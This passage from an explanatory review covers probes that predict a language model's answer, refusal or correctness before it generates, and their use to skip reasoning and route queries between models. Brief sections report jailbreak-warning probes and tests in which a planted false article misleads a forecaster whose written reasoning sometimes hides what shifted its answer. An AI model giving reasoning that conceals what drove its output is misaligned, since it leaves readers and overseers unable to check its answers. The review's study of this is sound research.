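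A system allowed to mispredict one in ten of the model's answers loses almost no accuracy, because the probe is sometimes right when the model would have been wrong. Suppose the probe answers 600 of 1,000 two-option questions and differs from the model's reasoned answer on 60. In each of those 60 cases, either the probe or the model must be right. If the model would have been right in 32 cases and wrong in 28, skipping the reasoning loses four correct answers out of 1,000, or 0.4 points. Ashok and May found that the model tended to be wrong more often on the questions where the probe mispredicted its answer.

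Ashok and May also adapted the tasks to suit this method, cutting every multiple-choice question down to the right option and one wrong one, and reducing sentiment to positive or not positive. On the multiple-choice sets, the probe was confident about only 37% of questions on average, so much of the 65% saving presumably came from easier tasks.

Ashok and May don't compare their probe with a model told to answer immediately, which would save nearly all the reasoning tokens without a probe. If explaining its view of a film review doesn't help the model classify it, an operator can drop the explanation. They also don't compare the probe with a classifier that reads only the text, the kind that beat the correctness direction on familiar trivia questions. Fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough for training and calibration, but they used up to 50,000 per dataset, and with that much data the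 probe may partly be learning to recognise a positive review.

The method carried over to unfamiliar datasets with some loss of accuracy. For each multiple-choice and sentiment dataset, Ashok and May trained and calibrated a probe on the other datasets of the same type. The average saving was 81%, but accuracy fell by 2.3 points. The guarantee no longer applies here, and one would expect a threshold that is too lenient for the new questions to produce a higher saving and a larger loss. Results could still be good on individual datasets, such as OpenBookQA, another science set, where the system saved 68% and lost 0.4 points.

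Probes predicted the final answer better on larger Llama models, at least between 3 and 70 billion parameters. Ashok and May also report that probes do worse on prompts that lead to longer outputs, with a correlation of about −0.06. That is too weak to infer much about outputs far longer than the ones they tested, such as the thousands of tokens a reasoning model can write.

### Early warnings about other behaviour

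The same procedure can predict other properties of an answer if they can be reduced to a few labels. Ashok and May trained probes to predict whether the model would refuse or abstain after reasoning about the request. The probes were confident on 83% of prompts from WildJailbreak, a set of harmful and harmless requests, on 44% of those from SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, and on just over 15% of those from another set of such questions. Their confident predictions were right more than 90% of the time. According to the abstract of the revised conference version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, a warning system built on these probes reduced jailbreaking by 91%.

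Formatting errors were harder to predict. When the model had to reply in JSON, a structured data format, the probes made confident predictions on two of three datasets and none on the third. The rate at which their predictions matched the outcome fell as low as 84%, short of the 90% target. Predicting whether the model would be confident in its own answer was harder still, and the probes usually made predictions on only about 4% of questions.

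The probes did no better than chance at predicting whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong. Ashok and May suggest that a linear probe can't detect an error if the model lacks the knowledge to recognise it. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the earlier trivia results, where a probe on the question alone predicted errors fairly well. The two-option format may explain part of the difference, since a model that doesn't know the answers still gets half of these questions right by guessing, and no probe can predict which guesses will be right.

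### Forecasts that the model has mostly made already

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) skip reasoning on open-ended questions, where a probe has no fixed list of labels to choose from. They studied models trained to forecast real events. A typical question is which court will hold a rapper's first hearing on a terror charge, and the prompt usually includes summaries of news articles. They tested skipping on Eternis-Forecaster 32B.

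The method makes the model answer at once by adding an empty reasoning section after the prompt and opening the answer field, so that the next thing the model writes has to be the answer. On 302 test questions, this forced answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning 67% of the time. On two sets of questions drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage, it matched 64% of the time on one and 56% on the other, whose prompts contained almost no articles. The model's stated confidence was also nearly the same with and without reasoning.

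Reasoning improved accuracy on the test questions by only 1.9 points, and by less on the other two sets. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and led to the same wrong answer in 72%. Usually the right answer was not among the model's candidates, so reasoning could not select it.

To decide when to skip, Sarfati and colleagues take the eight most probable forced answers, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute the entropy:

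H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Two answers at 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33, and four equally likely answers give 1.39. The table shows accuracy on the test questions, split into thirds by entropy.

| Entropy of the forced answers | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
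| High | 9% | 13% |

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the system should answer immediately when entropy is low, reason when it is in the middle, and search for more evidence when it is high, because reasoning "barely helps" at high entropy. Their results don't support the last recommendation very well. Reasoning adds 4 points in both the middle and the high group, and with about 100 questions in each, it's hard to tell any of these gains apart. They did not test the search step.

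To test answering early, they used a simple classifier that combines the entropy with the probability of the top answer, its lead over the second and the number of distinct answers. If the classifier's score is above a fixed cut-off, the system returns the forced answer. Otherwise, the model reasons. This saved 30% to 47% of generated tokens across the question sets. Accuracy stayed within about 1 point of full reasoning on each set, and every confidence interval for the difference included zero.

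This classifier uses the model's output probabilities rather than its activations, so it isn't strictly a pre-generation probe. The system has to run the forced answer first, which Sarfati and colleagues estimate takes 50 to 70 times less compute than reasoning. They also trained activation probes on the smaller Eternis-Forecaster 8B, and a probe at the end of the prompt predicted whether the forecast would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.76. But they did not use these probes to decide when to skip reasoning, and a probe that predicts correctness well might make that decision poorly.

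Whether to skip reasoning depends on how much it would change the chance of a right answer. If a right answer scores 1 and reasoning carries a penalty of 0.03, reasoning is worthwhile for a question where it raises the chance from 35% to 39%, but not for one where it raises it from 54% to 56%, even though the second question is easier. It also isn't worthwhile on a question the model will get wrong with or without it. Sarfati and colleagues found that a gate based on the model's stated confidence helped little because the confidence reflected how hard a question was, not whether reasoning would change the answer.

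The claim of no measurable loss is also less impressive than it sounds, because never reasoning at all would lose only 1.9 points on the test questions. Skipping the reasoning on a random 40% of them would therefore lose about 0.8 points on average, which is also within 1 point of full reasoning. The classifier beat random skipping, but the possible gain was less than a point. For this model, an operator who cares mostly about cost could reasonably turn reasoning off for every forecast.

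### What the reader loses

When the written reasoning is skipped, the user gets an answer with no explanation. Ashok and May's probe returns only a label, and the forced forecast is a few words long.

How much this matters depends on how well the explanation reflects what produced the answer. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on the 8B forecaster by removing news articles from the prompt one at a time. Removing an article shifted the stated probability by more than 5 points in 460 cases. In 107 of these (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would have between two runs on the same prompt, so a reader would have had little sign that the article mattered.

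They also inserted a made-up article, and the reasoning was much more useful in this test. The model accepted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of 489 questions, and accepted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. Someone who reads the reasoning therefore has a good chance of noticing that a forecast rests on a dubious source. If the system skips the reasoning, the model may be just as easily misled, and the reader can't tell. The entropy gate doesn't prevent this, since a convincing false article could well make the model more certain of its answer, which would make the system more likely to skip the reasoning.

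Skipping the written reasoning also helps little on problems where the model has to work out the answer as it writes. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that activations during reasoning generally contain little information about steps further ahead. Even in a model trained on the tested tasks, a probe's five best guesses included the actual token more than half the time only for about the next two tokens. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) predicted whether a chain of thought would succeed on three mathematics datasets before the model had written anything, but its initial experiments suggest that prompting the model for an early answer may not draw out the information it already has. On such problems, a system may predict that the model is likely to succeed and still have no answer to return. It can still use the prediction to choose a model or a level of reasoning effort.

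## Routing mathematics and coding problems with one probe per model

A router sends each query to one of several models, ideally the cheapest one that will answer it correctly. Earlier routers for language models used only text, either the query alone or the query with a finished answer.

### Routers that use only text

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, built a cascade that queries several models in turn until one gives an acceptable answer. DistilBERT, a small language model, scores each answer between 0 and 1. In one test, the task was to tell from a financial headline where the price of gold was heading. The system kept the answer from GPT-J, a cheap model, if it scored above 0.96. Otherwise it queried J1-Large and kept that answer if it scored above 0.37. It used GPT-4 only if both scores were too low. This cost 80% less than sending every headline to GPT-4 and was 1.5% more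 accurate, since the cheaper models were right about some headlines that GPT-4 got wrong. Across three datasets, the cascade matched the best single model at 59% to 98% lower cost.

The drawback is that the system spends compute on every answer it rejects. *Hybrid LLM* (Ding, Mallick and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by predicting how hard the query is and choosing between a small and a large model before either generates an answer. The paper reports up to 40% fewer calls to the large model with no drop in quality.

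In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained routers mainly on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The router predicts the chance that a strong model's answer will beat a weak model's. On 160 open-ended questions, the best router closed half the quality gap between Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-4 by sending 13% of questions to GPT-4, while random routing needed to send 49%. The largest saving they report, a factor of 3.66, is the ratio of these two percentages, so it is relative to random routing, not to using GPT-4 for everything. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, closing half the gap required sending 34% of questions to GPT-4 with the best router and 50% with random routing. Routers trained on the votes alone did worse than random routing on GSM8K.

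These routers also worked on new pairs of models without retraining, which a correctness probe can't do because its weights are fitted to one model's activations.

Later comparisons were less encouraging. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) tested ten routing methods with 33 models on 21 datasets and found that most performed about equally well, while several, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) quotes averages from that benchmark of 68.0% for the best single model, 71.9% for the best router and 91.6% for a perfect choice of model on every question. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) covers 21 methods that work from a vector summary of the query's text. It attributes much of the gap between routers and perfect choice to the routers' failure to learn which particular questions each model gets right.

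In *HARISSA* (2026), a classifier given only the question predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, but only 0.53 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The wording can show that a puzzle is hard, but not whether a model knows a medical fact. A probe might supply that information. *HARISSA* also found that activations recorded after the answer predict correctness better than those at the end of the prompt. A router that decides before generation therefore gives up some information to avoid generating answers that it would reject.

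### One probe for each candidate

Lugoloobi and colleagues route problems among five candidates, each with its own probe. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a small model specialized for mathematics, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a model of the same size trained to reason at length. The other three are gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

The probes predict the result of a majority vote over five answers, so the model the router picks also writes five answers and returns the most common one. The reported costs cover all five answers, and an operator who generates only one would pay about a fifth as much. That operator would need new labels, however, because voting changes which problems a model gets right. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, voting raised accuracy from 80.9% to 82.7%. Generating five answers from every candidate model for the MATH test problems cost about $78 at the prices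 of Fireworks AI, a hosting company, and labeling a training set of similar size would cost about the same.

Lugoloobi and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems to choose each probe's layer, template position and penalty on large weights, and to calibrate its probabilities. They ran each chosen probe on the test problems only once.

The router then picks the candidate with the largest p − λc, its estimated chance of success minus its weighted cost. Suppose λ is 0.5, a small model has a cost of 0.10 and a large one a cost of 1.00. On an easy problem, the probes give the small model a 0.80 chance of success and the large one 0.95:

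small: 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.75

large: 0.95 − 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.45

The small model wins, although it is more likely to fail. On a hard problem, its chance falls to 0.20 and the large model's to 0.90:

small: 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15

large: 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40

The router now chooses the large model. With these costs and λ = 0.5, it does so only when the large model raises the chance of success by more than 0.5 × (1.00 − 0.10), or 45 percentage points. At λ = 0.1, an advantage of more than 9 points is enough.

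The rule has two weaknesses. Picking the highest of five noisy estimates favours candidates whose probes happen to be too optimistic about the problem. The cost c is also the same for every problem, although a hard problem usually takes more tokens than an easy one. (A router could instead predict the length of each answer.)

### What the router saved

The table gives accuracy and total cost on three sets of mathematics problems. The router's costs include reading the prompts, but the single candidates' costs cover only the answers. "Perfect choice" sends each problem to the cheapest candidate that solves it.

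| Test set | gpt-oss-20b, high effort | gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Router | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92.0%, $40.00 | 91.4%, $11.78 | 82.7%, $3.28 | 92.1%, $12.56 | 95.7%, $6.44 |
| AIME 2025 | 93.3%, $1.74 | 83.3%, $0.49 | 10.0%, $0.04 | 93.3%, $1.13 | 93.3%, $0.55 |
| GSM8K | 94.4%, $2.14 | 93.3%, $0.82 | 94.5%, $0.43 | 94.5%, $0.47 | 97.8%, $0.42 |

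In their conference abstract, Lugoloobi and colleagues claim that routing can outperform the best model while cutting costs by up to 70%. On MATH, the router matches the strongest candidate for 69% less, but the tables show a clear gain in accuracy only at a smaller saving, with 93.1% accuracy for $26.18, or 35% less than high effort. In their discussion, they compare $15 with $28, which would be a saving of 46%, but their tables give $40 for high effort.

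The router's 70% saving is less impressive next to using medium effort for every problem, which saves 71% and loses only 0.6 points of accuracy without a router. The router is 0.7 points more accurate than medium effort and about 7% more expensive. High effort is poor value on MATH, and the router uses it for only 1% of the problems.

The probes do pick out the right problems, though. The router sent 40% of the MATH problems to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 23% to low effort, 21% to medium effort and 16% to the DeepSeek model. A random split in the same proportions would have scored about 87%, 5 points below the router. The random split would have cost less, about $8, because the router sends the harder problems, which take more tokens, to the expensive candidates.

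On MATH, a perfect choice for each question would score 3.7 points above high effort, and the router's most accurate setting gains 1.1 of those points. Lugoloobi and colleagues also tried a router that generates all the answers first and favours the candidate whose five samples agree most. It scored 92.4% on MATH, below the best probe setting, at about twice the cost of high effort. On GSM8K, however, it scored 95.8%, higher than any probe setting in the tables.

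AIME 2025, a hard school competition, has only 30 problems, so each one changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. The router and high effort alone both solved 28, which gives a 95% confidence interval for accuracy of roughly 79% to 98%. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the router saved 37%, but the costs they quote, $1.15 for the router and $1.75 for high effort, give a saving of 34%. The router sent 16 problems to high effort, 13 to medium effort and one to the DeepSeek model. A random split in those proportions would have solved about 26 on average, so the evidence that the probes help on AIME is a difference of about two problems.

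On GSM8K, Lugoloobi and colleagues compare 94.5% accuracy for $0.34 with 94.4% for $2.40 at high effort. (Their tables give $0.43 and $2.14.) The cheaper result comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone. Matching that accuracy with the router costs $0.47, so an operator with this traffic would do better to use the small model for everything. A router could still be useful if the operator doesn't know in advance which kind of problem will arrive, but Lugoloobi and colleagues tested each dataset separately, so their results don't cover that case.

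The results also depend on picking a good λ. The router matched the strongest candidate at λ = 0.10 on MATH and λ = 0.04 on AIME. These values come from curves drawn on the test problems, but an operator has to choose λ beforehand. In the tables without prompt costs, the router does well at λ = 0.20 on MATH (91.7%) and GSM8K (94.6%), but on AIME it scores 86.7%, solving two fewer problems than high effort.

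### Predictions get worse as the model reasons longer

Success becomes harder to predict when the model reasons more, which is the main weakness that Lugoloobi and colleagues identify. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe's average AUROC fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. This is a problem for routing because a bad prediction about the most expensive candidate wastes the most money.

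However, the AUROC is an average over three datasets and the accuracy is for MATH alone. The separate figures, which average to slightly different values, look less uniform:

| Reasoning effort | MATH: AUROC (accuracy) | GSM8K: AUROC (accuracy) | AIME 2025: AUROC (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.845 (86.6%) | 0.761 (90.0%) | 0.778 (40.0%) |
| Medium | 0.850 (91.4%) | 0.629 (93.3%) | 0.568 (83.3%) |
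| High | 0.860 (92.0%) | 0.686 (94.4%) | 0.286 (93.3%) |

The AUROC did not fall on MATH. Most of the drop in the average comes from AIME, where the model failed only two problems at high effort. The AUROC of 0.286 there depends entirely on where the probe ranked those two, so it is very weak evidence of how the probe would do on other problems.

A set of about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) provides better evidence. The AUROC on these problems fell from 0.79 to 0.69 as accuracy rose from 60.3% to 83.7%. The DeepSeek model's probe also had a lower AUROC on MATH, at 0.739, compared with 0.838 for the ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.846 for the mathematics version. So longer reasoning probably makes success harder to predict, but the effect is smaller than the headline average suggests and doesn't appear on every dataset.

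Lugoloobi and colleagues explain the fall by distinguishing how hard a problem is for people from how hard it is for the model. The AMC problems come with difficulty scores based on students' results. Probes on the prompt predicted the order of these scores well, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 (1 would be a perfect match). They predicted the models' own success rates less well, and for gpt-oss-20b the correlation fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high. At higher effort, the model also wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. On this account, the model's reasoning follows human difficulty more closely as effort increases, and a linear probe is less able to detect the signal of the model's own likely failure.

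Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest using non-linear probes to test whether the information is gone from the activations or only harder for a linear probe to read. If it is still there in a more complicated form, a non-linear probe should recover it.

A simpler explanation is that the outcome depends more on what happens during the reasoning, and the remaining failures are hard to predict from the question by any method. The text-only baselines support this. On AMC, the AUROC of a classifier that uses only word frequencies fell from 0.69 to 0.63 over the same range of effort. That classifier doesn't use activations, so a change in how the model stores information can't explain the drop. If this explanation is right, a better probe would help only a little, and an operator would do better to check the reasoning as the model writes it.

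The same classifier is also a baseline for measuring how much the activations add. On MATH, it had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.78 for gpt-oss-20b, against 0.85 to 0.86 for the probes. The routing tables don't include it, so it's unclear how much of the saving an operator could get from the words alone. They do include MIRT Router, which relies on a statistical model of question difficulty. It sent 94% of the MATH problems to high effort and scored 92.0% for $38.60, but this is only one setting, and it might have done better with a different balance between cost and accuracy.

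### Other datasets and code

A probe trained on one set of mathematics problems can fail on another. For gpt-oss-20b at medium effort, the probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.540 on MATH, little better than guessing, against 0.850 for the probe trained on MATH. The MATH probe scored 0.725 on GSM8K, higher than the 0.629 of the probe trained on GSM8K. MATH covers a wider range of difficulty and provides more wrong answers to learn from, which may be why probes trained on it transfer better. The losses were smaller for the Qwen models. For example, the GSM8K probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an AUROC of 0.794 on MATH.

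Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes for coding problems but did not route any. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the probes had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.91 for two Qwen coding models and 0.67 to 0.71 for gpt-oss-20b. Using word frequencies alone gave 0.84 to 0.86 for the Qwen models and 0.64 to 0.66 for gpt-oss-20b. For the DeepSeek model, word frequencies did slightly better (0.83) than the probe (0.81).

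The coding label would also need to change before a router could use it. The label counts a problem as solved if any of five programs passes all the tests, but a user who receives one program needs to know whether that program works. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* uses a more suitable label, whether the model's first attempt passes. It also tests whether the probe is only detecting prompt length, by fitting each of the activation's 2,560 numbers to prompt length and training a probe on what is left over. Neither experiment shows what a coding router would save.

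### The cost of reading every prompt

The router compares the candidates using activations from all of them, so every model has to process the prompt, including those that will never answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues left this cost out of their first tables and added it in an appendix. At λ = 1, where the router gives cost the most weight, the total rose from $5.34 to $5.56 on MATH and from $0.41 to $0.43 on GSM8K, or about 4% to 5%. The runs are not strictly comparable, since accuracy also changed slightly, and at λ = 0 the total on MATH was lower with the prompts included. The main result, a 69% saving on MATH, already includes the cost of processing the prompts.

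The extra cost is small because the prompts are short and the answers are long. It would be relatively large for a question about a 10,000-token document. At the Fireworks prices, one pass through each of the three models would cost $0.0047 before any answer is written, more than three times the $0.0013 it would cost to have gpt-oss-20b read the document and write a 2,000-token answer.

An operator also needs access to every candidate model's activations. Providers of closed models generally don't offer this, so a router has to predict a closed model's success from another model's activations.

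## Routing to closed models by reading an open one

Customers of closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 cannot train a probe on those models' activations, because no provider is known to share them, according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026).

In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) avoid this problem by using two models. An open model, the encoder, reads the prompt, and a probe on its activations predicts whether a different model, the target, would answer correctly. Training requires only graded answers from the target, which any paying customer can collect. They call the design a prefill router because the encoder only processes the prompt (prefill) and doesn't generate an answer.

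### From the encoder's activations to a choice of model

Varshney and colleagues compress the encoder's activations with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and keep 50 to 300 of these directions. PCA does not use the labels, so it can discard a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones if the activations vary little along it.

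They consider only the upper half of the encoder's layers and choose among them by Fisher separability:

J = |μ₁ − μ₀|² / (tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀)

μ₁ is the average compressed activation for questions the target answered correctly, and μ₀ is the average for those it got wrong. Each tr Σ is the spread within one group, which is the sum of the variances of the numbers in the compressed activation. J is high when the two averages are far apart compared with the spread around them.

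Suppose at one layer the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), and each number has a variance of 0.5 in both groups. The squared distance between the averages is 4 and the total spread is 2, so J = 2. At another layer the averages are (6, 2) and (2, 2), but each variance is 8. The squared distance is 16 and the total spread is 32, so J = 0.5. The first layer is the better choice, even though its averages are closer together.

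Varshney and colleagues compared J with other simple rules for picking a layer, and J ranked first or tied for first in 16 of 18 combinations of encoder and candidate pool. But the choice of layer matters less than the choice of encoder. With Qwen3.5-122B as the encoder for a pool of large models, the average AUROC was 0.850 at the layer with the highest J, 0.844 at the last layer and 0.834 for a layer picked at random. With gpt-oss-20b as the encoder, the best layer reached only about 0.80.

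A small neural network called SharedTrunkNet turns the compressed activations into one probability of success for each candidate. Its input joins the features chosen for every candidate, so it has 1,100 numbers when there are 11 candidates with 100 features each. Varshney and colleagues train ten copies from different random starting points, keep the five that do best on validation data and average their predictions.

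Varshney and colleagues rely on the joint training to put these probabilities on the same scale. They calibrated the text-based routers separately, using Platt scaling and other methods. They check the result with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. For the pool of large models, SharedTrunkNet scored 0.151 and the best text-based router 0.176. But the Brier score also improves when a probe ranks questions better, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean better calibration.

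Like the mathematics router, this router chooses a model by weighing each candidate's predicted chance of success against its cost. It estimates the cost from the prompt's length and the median length of the candidate's answers in training.

### Results on three pools of models

Varshney and colleagues trained and tested a router on each of three pools. The frontier pool has 11 large models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and questions from 10 benchmarks. The small pool has 20 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and questions from 18 benchmarks. The data for both pools came from LLMRouterBench.

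They collected the data for the mixed pool themselves. The pool's nine models range from gpt-oss-20b to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Its questions come from MMLU-Pro (a broad set of exam questions), LiveCodeBench, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, a set of very hard expert questions).

| Pool | Best single model | Perfect choice | Gain, prefill router | Gain, best text-based router | Saving against the most expensive model, prefill (text) |
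|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 65.4% | 89.3% | 10.9 points | 8.3 points | 74.3% (69.5%) |
| Small | 71.2% | 92.0% | 4.2 points | 2.8 points | 64.2% (53.7%) |
| Mixed | 82.2% | 89.4% | 1.2 points | 1.1 points | 29.3% (16.4%) |

The gains are over the best single model. On the frontier pool, perfect choice would gain 23.9 points over that model, and the router's 10.9 points are 45.6% of this headroom. The share was 20.4% on the small pool and 17.3% on the mixed one. (The frontier figure may even be too low. Every model failed 14.2% of the questions in that pool, which would put perfect choice at 85.8% and the router's share at about 53%.)

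Varshney and colleagues attribute the small gain on the mixed pool to how often its models agreed. On 52.5% of the questions all nine models were right, and on 12.8% all nine were wrong, so the choice of model mattered for only about a third. On the frontier pool it mattered for 61.5%. Agreement can't be the whole explanation, because the models in the small pool disagreed on 86% of the questions and the router gained less than half as much there as on the frontier pool.

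The prefill router's lead in accuracy over text-based routing is statistically clear only on the frontier pool. Varshney and colleagues resampled the test questions and compared each router's highest accuracy across all trade-offs between accuracy and cost. The prefill router beat the strongest text-based router by 3.0 points on the frontier pool (95% interval 1.6 to 4.3), 1.4 points on the small pool (0.0 to 2.5) and 0.1 points on the mixed pool (−0.7 to 0.8). It was clearly ahead on all three pools in AUROC, Brier score and a measure that combines accuracy with cost.

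Even the 1.2-point gain on the mixed pool depends on averaging five networks. Single copies of SharedTrunkNet averaged 82.3%, about the same as the best model alone, and single copies of the text-based router averaged 82.6%. For this pool, which has the newest models, the reason to read activations is cost.

### What the savings are measured against

The 74.3% saving on the frontier pool is relative to sending every question to the most expensive model. Two other comparisons are possible using an appendix that gives costs for the 1,469 test questions at nearly the same accuracy, including the cost of running the encoder. In the table below, the most expensive model's cost is estimated from the stated saving.

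| Alternative to the prefill router (76.0%, $40.14) | Accuracy | Cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive model for everything | at most 65.4% | about $155 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro for everything | 65.4% | $81.79 | 51% |
| A text-based router | 70.1% | $44.51 | 10% |

An operator would save 51% by using the router instead of sending every query to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate single model in the pool. The 74% saving is relative to sending every query to the most expensive model, which an operator who had tested the candidates would never do, because that model costs about twice as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro and is less accurate. An operator who already has a text-based router would save only 10%.

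This last comparison also doesn't use the strongest text-based router. The best one in the main results was about 74% accurate, and the prefill router beat it by 2.6 points at about 16% lower cost. On the mixed pool, the same calculation puts the prefill router's cost about 15% lower at practically the same accuracy.

A simpler baseline would be to find which model does best on each benchmark and always use it for that benchmark's questions. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, found that this rule was competitive with more elaborate text-based routers when the training and test questions came from the same benchmarks. None of the six routers in Varshney and colleagues' main comparison works this way. Some of the 10.9 points may therefore come from recognising which of ten benchmarks a question belongs to, which is far easier than judging the question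 itself.

### Self-knowledge or problem difficulty

Varshney and colleagues report that a different model, used as an encoder, can predict a model's success better than that model's own activations can. Qwen3.5-122B was the best of six encoders for every frontier candidate, with AUROCs from 0.80 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4. But none of the frontier candidates was also used as an encoder, so these results don't show how well their own activations would have predicted their success. Only a closed model's provider could make that comparison.

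The mixed pool is a better test because six of its nine target models also served as encoders. Averaged over all nine targets, the AUROC was 0.87 for each of the two Qwen3.5 encoders, 0.82 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.75 for Nemotron Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model.

When one model's activations predict another model's success well, this suggests that correctness probes mostly detect features of the question, such as its difficulty and topic, and that some models represent these features better than others. If the probes mainly detected a model's private knowledge of what it can answer, that model's own activations should predict its success best. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict each other's correctness. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. However, those predictors also saw the answer,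 so they had more information than a probe on the prompt.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on a model's own activations with probes on other models' activations, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and only the question as input. On the full test sets, a model's own activations generally gave no advantage.

Ashuach and colleagues then noticed that this comparison could hide private knowledge. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A probe that detects what Llama knows from its activations will therefore also predict whether Qwen is right on most questions, even if Qwen has private knowledge of its own. To remove this effect, they trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong.

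On these questions, a model's own activations did better in all nine factual comparisons, by about 5%. They still had no advantage in mathematics. A plausible reason is that remembering a fact depends on what a particular model learned in training, whereas a hard mathematics problem is hard for most models.

This matters for routing because the choice of model affects accuracy only when the candidates disagree. A router can decide when to pay for a stronger model from the question's difficulty alone. Choosing between two equally strong models requires knowing which one will fail, and on factual questions a foreign encoder lacks part of that information. It can still learn from the labels that one model is weak at, say, chemistry. But on the questions where the models disagreed, all of Ashuach and colleagues' probes, including those on the model's own activations, did much worse than on the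 full sets.

Some of the signal may be the question's answer format, which is simpler than either difficulty or self-knowledge. Torti and colleagues tested a router that finds the 100 training questions most similar to a new one and picks the model with the best balance of accuracy and cost on them. They tested it on whole benchmarks left out of its training data. The router worked better when it measured similarity with the activations of Qwen2.5-7B than with a standard summary of the text. On RouterBench, a collection of seven benchmarks, nearly all of the similar questions found with activations had the same answer format as the new one, either multiple-choice or free-form, compared with 76% of those found with the text summary.

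Torti and colleagues restricted the text-based version to searching among questions with the same answer format. This recovered about 92% of the gain on RouterBench but only about 27% on SPROUT, a second collection, so answer format does not fully explain the gain.

### Unfamiliar questions and the cost of the encoder

Varshney and colleagues took their training and test questions from the same benchmarks, but real traffic is unlikely to match the training questions so closely. They also ran two harder tests on the mixed pool. A router trained on the science and technical questions in MMLU-Pro lost only 0.7 points of accuracy on the humanities and social sciences. When they held HLE out of training, the loss was 11.4 points. The average AUROC was then 0.64, still better than the text-based routers, which reached 0.55 at most. An operator whose traffic shifted this much could easily lose more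 than the router had gained.

Torti and colleagues retested SharedTrunkNet on held-out benchmarks, using the 7-billion-parameter encoder and adapting the training to their own measure, accuracy minus a weighted cost. Averaged over 13 cost weights, it scored 0.695 on RouterBench, above the best single model (0.662) but slightly below the method based on similar questions (0.701). On SPROUT it scored 0.783, above both the best single model (0.758) and the method based on similar questions (0.773). When cost had no weight, none of the routers they tested beat the best single model, so the benefit on unfamiliar questions came from lower cost rather than higher accuracy.

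Calibration can also fail on new traffic. Morishige (2026), in *I looked into how the prefill router in NVIDIA NeMo Switchyard works*, built a similar router to choose between a cheap and an expensive model. With Qwen3.6-35B as the encoder, the AUROC was 0.94 on 237 held-out cases that resembled the training data. On 47 everyday prompts it was still 0.88, but the probabilities bunched between 0.4 and 0.6. The router used the cheap model only if its score was at least 0.8, so it sent almost everything to the expensive one. It made the right choice for 35 prompts, compared with 31 for always using the expensive model. Platt scaling did not help. This was one engineer's small test, but the same threshold problem appeared when correctness probes moved from trivia to other questions.

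The encoder also has to run on every query. Varshney and colleagues calculated that this makes up 0.76% of the router's total cost, but that figure is for Qwen3.5-35B, not the 122-billion-parameter model with the best results. The smaller model seems the better choice, since its average AUROC was within a point of the larger one's on all three pools.

The 0.76% figure is also based on a price of about 16 cents per million tokens. An operator who needs the encoder's activations will usually have to run the model on its own hardware, where the cost per query comes close to that price only if the machines stay busy. A company that already serves the encoder to its users can add the router cheaply. A company that would have to rent hardware just for routing may find a text-based router cheaper, particularly if its traffic is light.

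## Predicting how long the answer will be as well as whether it is right

The router for mathematics problems assumes one typical cost for each model, and Varshney and colleagues assume each model's median answer length. But a reasoning model writes far more on some problems than on others. *Scout Before You Route* (Milios and Pal, 2026) tested five candidate models on LiveCodeBench and found that problems at the 90th percentile of answer length took 11 to 121 times as many tokens as those at the 10th, depending on the model. A fixed estimate therefore overstates a model's cost on problems where its answers are short and understates it where they are long.

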